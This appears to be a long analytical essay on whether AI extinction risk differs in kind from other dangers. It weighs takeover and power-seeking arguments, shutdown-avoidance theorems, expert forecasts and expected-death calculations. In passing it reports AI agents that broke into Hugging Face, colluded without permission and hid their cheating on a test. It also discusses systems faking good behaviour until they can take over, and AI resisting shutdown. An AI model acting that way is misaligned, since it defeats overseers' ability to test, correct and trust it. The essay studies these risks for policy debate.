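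Each part of this argument is plausible, but some parts have better support than others. Small experiments have shown that training can produce goals nobody intended. It is less clear that such goals would differ from ours enough to kill us, or that the mismatch would stay hidden until it was too late. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act quickly, and that confidence is much harder to justify than the claim that the danger would remain after political reform.

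### A danger that can plan

An AI system might look for the weakest part of our defenses, and it might read our plans for new ones and prepare for them, so its nearest precedents are human enemies. A flood can't do either, and a virus can evolve to escape a vaccine but can't read the plans for next year's vaccine.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* concludes from the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas that a small, well-organised group can take over a large society by seizing a few important positions. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force, largely by allying with peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro had only a few hundred men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, during a civil war and after disease had weakened the population. But both men had a lot of luck and local help, and a superintelligence might get neither.

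Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, seems closer to AI. It made the machines spin until they failed while showing their operators false readings. Still, the worm only carried out a plan that people had designed.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether AI systems would plan against us at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to run together:

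- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim would make instrumental convergence an existential threat, and Thorstad thinks nobody has established it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could have several goals too. If its only misalignment were caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. To be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear, it would have to give human control very little weight compared with its other goals.

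Thorstad doubts that training would go so badly wrong. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but both the agent and the game were very simple. Language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

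This is a good answer to the old worry that a powerful machine would take its instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task. MIRI points out that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without having the values behind them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different values to the four outcomes at random, there is a one in four chance that being switched off is best. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the chance would be one in a hundred. So most ways of assigning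 values give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the off switch with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, where it can do any of 300 harmless things, such as counting different sheep. Dreamland contains 300 of the 303 outcomes, so by the same reasoning about 99% of agents would go there, and the whole problem would be easily solved. If we object that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep as much the same, we admit that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour.

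He also objects that real agents don't get their values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't make most people likely to be criminals.

The theorem therefore does not prove that AI would cause a catastrophe. But Thorstad has shown only that the leading arguments fall short, so AI systems could still be dangerous. His examples of the bank and the old lady rely on human scruples, which most people get from their nature and upbringing. We don't yet know whether training gives an AI anything as dependable.

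Another objection is that there is no planner to worry about. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares large AI models to writing, markets and bureaucracies. A language model sums up what millions of people have written, much as a price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. We talk about chatbots as if they were characters because stories about characters are easy to follow, just as we talk about what "the market" wants.

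If this is right, we already know what kind of remedy to look for. Societies tempered print with editors and libel laws, and markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators. Farrell and colleagues accept that somebody could one day build an artificial agent, but say that making current models larger won't produce one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* in 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

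The comparison explains a lot about how AI could change culture and work. It is less convincing about what AI can do, because a system's origins in human writing don't limit what it does once developers train it to complete tasks and connect it to other computers. The loss-of-control argument also applies to a machine without motives of its own, as long as its behaviour steadily pushes towards some outcome. Farrell and colleagues themselves give an example of unintended harm, in which central banks watched a few key figures, neglected the housing market and helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

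### The good-intentions test

If greed or carelessness were the whole problem, developers who sincerely wanted to make a superintelligence safe would know how. Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies, so what its researchers say is a useful test of whether such developers do know.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His admission went further than many reports suggested, because he also said the company was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem, as quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger runs the research that would have to produce such a plan, so he is in a good position to know. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon, whose resignation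 prompted the remark, said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work.

Anthropic is an imperfect test of whether good intentions are enough, because it has to keep up with rivals. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quotes its promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but the promise doesn't remove that pressure. Researchers with thirty years and no competitors might find a solution, and MIRI itself thinks that safe methods probably exist in principle. So good intentions are not enough at present, but they might be with more time and less competition.

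The main objection is that engineers don't need to understand a system fully to control it. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by a researcher who works on alignment, compares AI to Microsoft Windows. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, written over decades, and nobody understands all of it. Experts still find new security holes, yet people use it every day. The researcher adds that developers have more control over their models than parents have over their children, and shape them well enough that hundreds of millions of people find them useful.

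Windows is probably the nearest precedent for this feature of AI, and a fairly reassuring one. But Microsoft keeps Windows safe by repairing faults after someone finds them, which works only if the faults do limited damage and the software doesn't resist the repair.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is that researchers can test their methods only while an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Those methods have to work later, when the system could do both.

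*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him pretend dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well. But the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he would do with a real army.

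If an AI behaves well in a thousand independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But this bound doesn't apply to a situation that differs in some important way, such as one where the system could really take over.

Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would test only systems foolish enough to believe it. They also compare current evidence to Newton's physics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries. An engineer who relied on it to send a parcel to a distant planet at nearly the speed of light would have failed, and the only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

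Some engineers succeed the first time. Space probes are the nearest precedent, since nobody can retrieve one for repairs. Many have worked, but their designers had a precise theory of how a probe moves and could test most of its parts on Earth. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable.

The reviewer who made the comparison with Windows thinks the gap is an illusion because AI improves continuously. It would match the best individual hacker first, then the best team, then a powerful government. People would use each generation, see it fail in larger and larger ways, and learn from the failures, with better AI to help them. If disaster came anyway, the reviewer writes, it would be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

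One commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* replies that failures people can study differ from a failure that "kills the observer", however gradually we get from one to the other. Another commenter describes how researchers could run out of failures to study. Suppose AI systems learn to hide bad intentions reliably at one level of ability, but can't take over until they reach a much higher one. Researchers could then study only the systems that were bad at hiding, and would have to hope that the same methods worked on the rest.

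Continuous progress makes a first-time failure less likely, because people can learn more before the stakes become extreme, but it doesn't remove the last untested step. How dangerous that step would be depends on how closely the final situation resembled the earlier ones. A new setting need not cause a failure. Another commenter gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia.

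The reviewer also complains that no evidence from today's systems seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. A more pessimistic reader replied that some evidence would count, such as developers bringing failures in their own safety tests close to zero, or fully explaining how GPT-2 Small, a tiny and very old language model, works. These standards are demanding, but researchers could meet them.

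### Who would gain

Political remedies often begin by identifying who gains from a problem. A government can tax a polluter's profits or threaten to take away what an invader hopes to win. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no human winner to tax or threaten. The closest comparison is an all-out nuclear war, which would also ruin the country that started it.

Many people gain from risking the loss of control over AI, even though nobody would gain from the disaster itself, so this difference from ordinary politics is weaker than it looks. Founders, investors and employees can earn fortunes for years before anything goes wrong, and governments can hope for military superiority. Licences, fines and public ownership would still affect those people's choices. Asking who benefits can therefore help in deciding how to stop a dangerous project, though it is useless for bargaining with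 a system that has already escaped.

The system itself might gain from keeping us alive. The economist Henry Thompson argues that a powerful AI with no concern for human welfare would still respond to incentives. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines one that wants zinc to make paperclips, while people own the zinc. If people can punish theft, it will buy the zinc. Thompson then takes away our advantages one at a time:

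- If people can't punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, it will limit what it takes so that they don't leave.
- If they can't leave either, a patient AI will behave like a sensible dictator and take only part of what they produce, because ruined people produce nothing.
- If it has no lasting interest in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance.

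The worst outcome therefore requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't interest in the future. Some invented numbers show how patience protects people in the second case. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. The AI can take everything now, after which they produce nothing, or take 40 every year. If it values next year's goods at a fraction *d* of this year's, the yearly takings are worth

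40 + 40*d* + 40*d*² + … = 40 / (1 − *d*)

This is more than 100 whenever *d* is above 0.6, so the AI doesn't need to be very patient to spare them.

The result depends on people being the best use of the land and energy they use up. If the AI could replace them with machines that produced 60 a year from the same resources, it would do better to get rid of them, however patient it was. Human rulers have never had that option, because they have always needed human workers. Even in Thompson's best cases, people would live forever under an AI that took as much as it could without ruining them. They would have avoided extinction but still suffered an existential catastrophe.

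### Everyone at risk, and the power of knowledge

Someone who lives far from any data centre and has never used AI could still die if a superintelligence took over. That makes the decision to build one unusually hard to justify to other people, but it hardly distinguishes AI from other global risks. Climate change affects the whole planet, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might too.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a broader objection to treating loss of control as the special danger. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever or whatever used it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could help someone find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everybody. Nobody knows whether such a recipe exists.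 Bostrom coined the term "vulnerable world hypothesis" for the suspicion that one does.

There are some worrying hints. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse it infected. Others were working, out of curiosity, towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones. When they realised that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, many publicly gave up the work.

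A recipe for ruin also needs someone willing to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world. Nielsen cites a historian's estimate that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, mainly because its members weren't good enough at using their weapons. A superintelligence could give the next such group the skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

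Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to fail. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Nielsen even thinks alignment research may increase the danger. Training on human feedback, an alignment technique, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start the current race.

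Nielsen's argument partly supports people who see AI danger as a familiar problem. Governments already control dangerous materials, and companies already screen some orders for synthetic DNA, so the remedies are of a familiar kind. But Nielsen thinks almost no institutions today are able to govern such power, and he takes extinction as seriously as Yudkowsky and Soares do. He also says that rogue AI could happen.

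Control still matters more than he allows. Police can look for a cult, infiltrate it and arrest its leaders, and most people who learned of its plans would want to stop it. An AI system pursuing the same end could be faster than the police and have copies in many places. A defence that works against the cult might not work against the AI system, even if both used the same virus.

### Comparison with other dangers

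The table shows how far the five features apply to four other dangers. It describes the worst plausible form of each.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Climate change | Colonial conquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source of harm can plan around countermeasures | No, but the governments that own them can | No, though pathogens evolve and attackers can plan | No, though people who profit can resist new rules | Yes |
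| Good intentions are not enough to make it safe | Mostly no: governments could agree to dismantle them | Partly: well-meaning scientists could create one by accident | No: people know that cutting emissions works | No: the conquerors could have stayed at home |
| There may be no second attempt | Yes, in an all-out war | Yes, for the deadliest | Partly: harm builds up slowly, but some is permanent | Yes, for many conquered peoples |
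| No human group need benefit | Yes, in an all-out war | Yes | No: people gain from burning fuel | No: the conquerors gained |
| Everyone is at risk | Nearly everyone | Yes | Yes, but very unequally | No |

Each of the five features appears somewhere in the table, at least in part, so none is wholly unprecedented, but no column has all five. Colonial conquest is the only listed danger whose source could plan, and it did not endanger most of the world's people, including the conquerors.

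The novelty of this combination is weak evidence that the risk is different in kind, because people who worry about AI chose the features, and another list could just as easily make nuclear weapons look unique. A feature matters only if it makes the remedies that work for other risks fail. The facts that nobody would win and everyone would be exposed do little to make them fail, since both are also true of nuclear war, which governments have so far avoided through treaties and deterrence.

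Each of the other three features is manageable alone, but they do more damage in combination. If a system can plan, it may pass inspectors' tests even if it is unsafe. If nobody knows how to make it safe, engineers won't know how to comply with a law requiring safety. And if the first serious failure is irreversible, there will be no inquiry to improve the law.

People with good intentions could avoid the danger from AI by not building a superintelligence, which is the remedy that Yudkowsky and Soares want. But they could also decide to build one to cure diseases or end poverty, whereas a conqueror who meant no harm would have stayed at home. Among the other dangers, engineered pathogens are the most similar, because well-meaning researchers could create them too. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria showed that researchers can stop once they recognise a danger.

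### Whether every danger comes down to human failings

If people can always choose not to build a dangerous machine, the real problem may be human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten our existence only if people are careless, ignorant, selfish or badly organised. If so, we can reduce the danger by reducing those failings. We have good reasons to do that anyway, so there would be little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

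People choose what to build, whom to trust and when to ignore a warning, and better choices would prevent many AI disasters. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that every disaster would involve a human failing. Several research groups could each publish harmless results that someone later combines into something dangerous, even though none of the groups did anything wrong.

A defender of the argument can reply that the groups should have coordinated, or that whoever combined their results should have been more careful. But the same kind of reply could be made about any technological disaster, which makes the argument true by definition and no help in deciding what to do. If a plane crashes because a metal part cracked, the crash also depended on someone's decision to fly, but investigators still need to know why the part failed.

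For the argument to be useful, its proponents have to say which failings matter and how to correct them. For example, engineers might be too ready to trust a system that has passed its tests. To correct that, we would first need to know how a system could pass its tests and still be dangerous, which is the kind of research the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some failings may also be impossible to correct in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's most distinguished researchers, disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong. If experts can be that mistaken after decades of work, asking developers to be wiser offers little protection, which strengthens the case for preventing them from building a superintelligence at all.

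## Comparing an uncertain catastrophe with harms already happening

A new kind of danger can deserve less attention than an old one if it is less likely or less harmful, or if nothing we do would make a difference. Extinction would kill everyone, but people disagree about how likely it is and whether we could do anything to prevent it. The best-known estimates of AI risk are often about outcomes much less severe than extinction.

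### The 21.5% estimate

The most thorough comparison of AI's dangers is a June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, which lets experts revise their anonymous ratings after seeing everyone else's. The study involved 272 experts working in 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 were qualified to rate AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

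For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective measures. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
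|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards in place. So the panel thought that, if governments and companies made a reasonable effort, inequality and concentrated power were slightly more likely than misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Given these results, the 21.5% figure doesn't show that inequality is a side issue.

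The 21.5% also covers more than loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, and the harm could come from criminals or accidents as well as from misaligned systems.

The threshold for a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was far below extinction. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,300 worldwide. A wave of unemployment could easily cost $100 billion without killing anybody, which may partly explain why the familiar problems scored so high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm at the same level of the scale may not be equally severe. For example, permanent authoritarian rule shared the top level with a million deaths, though they thought it might belong with more than 100 million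 deaths.

The panel may have been more worried than most experts. Some members had put themselves forward, and everyone rated the risks in their own field, where people tend to see the most danger. They were also specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

### Forecasts of larger disasters and of extinction

Estimates fall sharply for a much larger disaster. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. It described a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI in 2030 can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for 2030 were 0.08% in the slow future and 1% in the rapid one. People who disagree about the danger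 may therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve.

The same experts thought political damage was much more likely. The median expert estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

Even a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated the chance of extinction itself between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events. The 3% chance of extinction that Saeri and colleagues cite from this tournament came from the experts, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

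People who work on AI safety are at the other end. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk in 2026. One commenter pointed out that people who expect human-level AI to be far away are unlikely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and avoid such summits.

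The main forecasts are about different outcomes and have different deadlines:

| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
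| Experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Answers also varied widely around the median within each group. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

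Individual researchers have since given high figures, especially during the quarrel of September 2026. Evan Hubinger's was more than 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports two higher figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, provided that there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show what researchers who stayed silent think.

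Older figures cited in arguments about extinction often measure something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the AI race should be halted to avoid extinction, and it supports this with Yoshua Bengio's 20% from 2023, which was the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Deadlines also change when forecasts are repeated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is largely true, but the essay turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into a forecast for 2030, which would be far more alarming.

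### Whether anyone's number deserves more trust

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well on them. The superforecasters' record on these questions is therefore no reason to prefer their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. The results also don't show that either group can predict an event that has never happened.

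The institute also had 22 people, some of them experts worried about AI risk and some sceptics, examine each other's reasons. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that their views barely changed, and a gap of about 20 percentage points remained between the two groups' estimates.

Other people change their minds very easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports surveys taken before and after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026, which lasted about an hour including questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The respondents had all come to hear a talk about a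 book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were hardly typical. Still, estimates that can change this much in an evening reflect people's mood more than they measure the risk.

The wording of the question also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction pushes them towards taking the idea seriously. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not among their main concerns. But researchers could worry most about something else and still think a 5% chance of AI killing everyone is worth guarding against.

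AI systems can't settle the matter either. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, including the published surveys. Someone who gets similar answers from several chatbots could easily conclude that experts agree.

### Counting only people now alive

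Many arguments for giving priority to extinction risk rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. We can leave them out and still see how the comparison works. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If *N* is the number of people, *p* the probability that AI kills them all, and *f* the fraction of that probability that some action removes, then

expected deaths = *N* × *p*

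expected lives saved = *N* × *p* × *f*

A 1% risk of extinction means 83 million expected deaths, while a 0.001% risk means 83,000. Expected deaths are an average over what might happen, which for a 1% risk is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone does. Lowering that risk from 1% to 0.99% would save 830,000 expected lives.

Now suppose that the same money could save 100,000 people for certain, through vaccines or clean water. The comparison depends on *p* and *f* together:

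| Risk of extinction | Removes 1/100 of it | Removes 1/10,000 | Removes 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 million lives | 83,000 | 830 |
| 1% | 830,000 | 8,300 | 83 |
| 0.001% | 830 | 8 | less than 1 |

The AI project does better than the health project in only two of the nine cases. For it to do better, the risk has to be above about 0.12% if the project removes one hundredth of it, or above 12% if the project removes one ten-thousandth.

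The answer may well depend more on *f*, the fraction of the risk that a measure would remove, than on *p*, the probability of extinction that people usually argue about. The median forecasts of extinction in the tournament differ by a factor of about eight, but a particular law or research grant could remove a hundredth of the risk, a millionth or none, and nobody has a good way to tell which. It could even increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues expected practical safeguards to remove almost half the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. That is encouraging, but the estimate covers the combined efforts of governments and companies everywhere, and the catastrophe in question is much smaller than extinction. The panel wasn't asked which measures would work or what they would cost.

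Multiplying the forecast probability of extinction by today's population of 8.3 billion works best for estimates covering the next decade or two, such as Hubinger's. It would be wrong to do this with a forecast for 2100, because most of today's adults will have died of something else by then.

Slowing AI down could also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 600,000 more people would die. That would offset most of the 830,000 expected lives saved if the pause removed one hundredth of a 1% extinction risk. But if the pause removed a tenth of that risk, it would save 8.3 million expected lives.

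### What expected deaths leave out

The calculation above is modest because it counts only living people. On that basis, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 83 lives. Bostrom estimated that at least 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. If all of them count, the same reduction is worth 100 million lives, more than almost anything a government could do for people today.

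When a calculation includes future people, a tiny, invented probability can outweigh everything else. Nobody could show that a research grant reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point rather than by zero, yet that guess would decide the whole budget. Leaving future people out tests whether the case for action depends on them, and doesn't imply that their lives are worthless. If the risk is 1% or more and a measure really reduces it, the case holds without them.

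A second objection is that experts disagree too much for anyone to put a single number into the formula. Suppose one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric average, which some forecasters prefer because it gives less weight to extreme values, is about 1.4%. The choice of average alone changes the expected deaths by a factor of about seven. An average could also be a number that neither expert believes.

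It makes more sense to check whether the decision changes across the whole range of probabilities. If a measure would be worth taking even at 0.1%, the two experts can agree on it without settling their argument. Their disagreement matters if the measure is worth taking only above 10%, and politicians shouldn't hide it by averaging their estimates.

The objection about present victims is harder to answer with a better calculation. The Dutch families wrongly accused of fraud by the tax administration had a claim to repayment because their government had harmed them. That claim would be just as strong if the same money could slightly reduce the risk of extinction. A court's job would be to hear their case, even if it knew of a more efficient way to save lives.

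But people who face a risk have claims too. If a company exposes somebody to a 1% chance of death without asking, that person can object now, even if nothing ever happens. Everyone alive, including the people AI is already harming, can therefore object to a company that risks their lives. The appeal to rights explains why a government can't simply abandon present victims, but it doesn't require the government to ignore everyone else until it has helped all of those victims.

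Expected deaths can also understate how bad extinction would be. A disaster certain to kill 83 million people has the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, but extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild. Someone could reasonably give extra weight to avoiding it for that reason.

### How unlikely a danger has to be before we can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price thinks much of the argument about exact numbers is unnecessary. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) defends a simple rule of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Its main target is the 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. By this rule, the editors needed to be extremely confident that extinction would not happen before they could dismiss it.

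The rule puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients with chest pain as possible heart attacks, although most turn out to be fine, because sending home a patient who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

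Price uses the risk of commercial flying as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. A one-in-10-million chance of extinction still means 830 expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher, though it covers most of a century rather than a single flight.

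Price argues that invented probabilities are a problem throughout risk management, not just in AI. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers thought the chance was about one in 100. No large trials had settled which figure was right, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Price also considers it reasonable to worry that we could do nothing if we had to avoid every tiny chance of disaster, but says the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny.

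Thorstad seems to want the burden of proof to fall instead on those who warn of existential risk. Governments have held summits on the subject and debated laws about it. He thinks this level of concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading argument for risk from power-seeking AI isn't strong enough. If the danger is less likely than those who warn of it think, poverty, global health and climate change become more attractive causes.

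Price and Thorstad disagree less than it appears, because investigating a danger is much cheaper than acting on it. A doctor will order a quick heart test on a weak suspicion but won't operate without better evidence. Price gives a good reason for governments to fund research on AI extinction risk and listen to the people who are worried. The same reasoning gives much less support to expensive or coercive measures, which could also do serious harm if the worry is mistaken. Funding this research doesn't require anyone to abandon health programmes, and Price wants researchers to work on the immediate and long-term risks of AI together.

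### Whether missing warning signs should lower the estimate

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, which Mohamed El Louadi finished at the end of November 2025, argues that Bayes's rule requires us to lower our estimates of the probability of extinction. The argument for extinction, El Louadi says, predicts three things: AI that keeps improving itself, AI that acts on its own with strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and impossible to fix. None of them had appeared in the sixty years since I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion.

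The principle is correct. If a theory predicts something and it doesn't happen, the theory becomes less likely. How much less depends on how confidently the theory predicted it by that date. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate of the danger and thinks that, even if the danger were real, there was an 80% chance of seeing no signs by the end of 2025. If there were no danger, there would certainly be no signs. The new estimate is

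(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) = 8.2%

If a real danger had only a 20% chance of showing no signs by then, the absence of signs would lower a 10% estimate to 2.2%. To lower it to Price's one in 10 million, the absence of signs would have to be about a million times more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one.

Most of the sixty years provide very little evidence about Good's theory, because it is about machines that are already extremely capable. A computer in 1985 could not have redesigned itself whether or not he was right. Only the last few years are a real test. We also can't learn much from the absence of lethal, unfixable misalignment on a global scale, because nobody would be writing papers about it if it had happened.

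Some of El Louadi's positive evidence is also weaker than it looks. El Louadi reports that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, and takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with a maximum score of 100%, so a system that already scores 90% can't gain 16 points, however much it improves. El Louadi also argues that AI's habit of flattering users shows too much deference to people, not a desire for power. But a system can have both traits, just as many courtiers flattered rulers while seeking power themselves.

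The list of missing signs looks weaker after the events of 2026 than it did in 2025. El Louadi wrote that people had originated every major advance in AI design, and that models had never shown sustained self-improvement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that those companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". This doesn't demonstrate that AI can improve itself without people, but the report of the companies' beliefs comes from those best placed to see it happening.

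El Louadi also described current models as narrow. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of new mathematics by AI. Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* article whose headline quoted someone saying, "They have annihilated my field of research". Such work makes it harder to argue that models can only recombine what people have given them, although original work in mathematics is not the same as original work on AI.

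Strategic behaviour came closest to appearing, when the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July cooperated without permission and disguised their cheating. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, warned that agents might one day earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. That is still a prediction, and the agents in July were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of planning anything larger.

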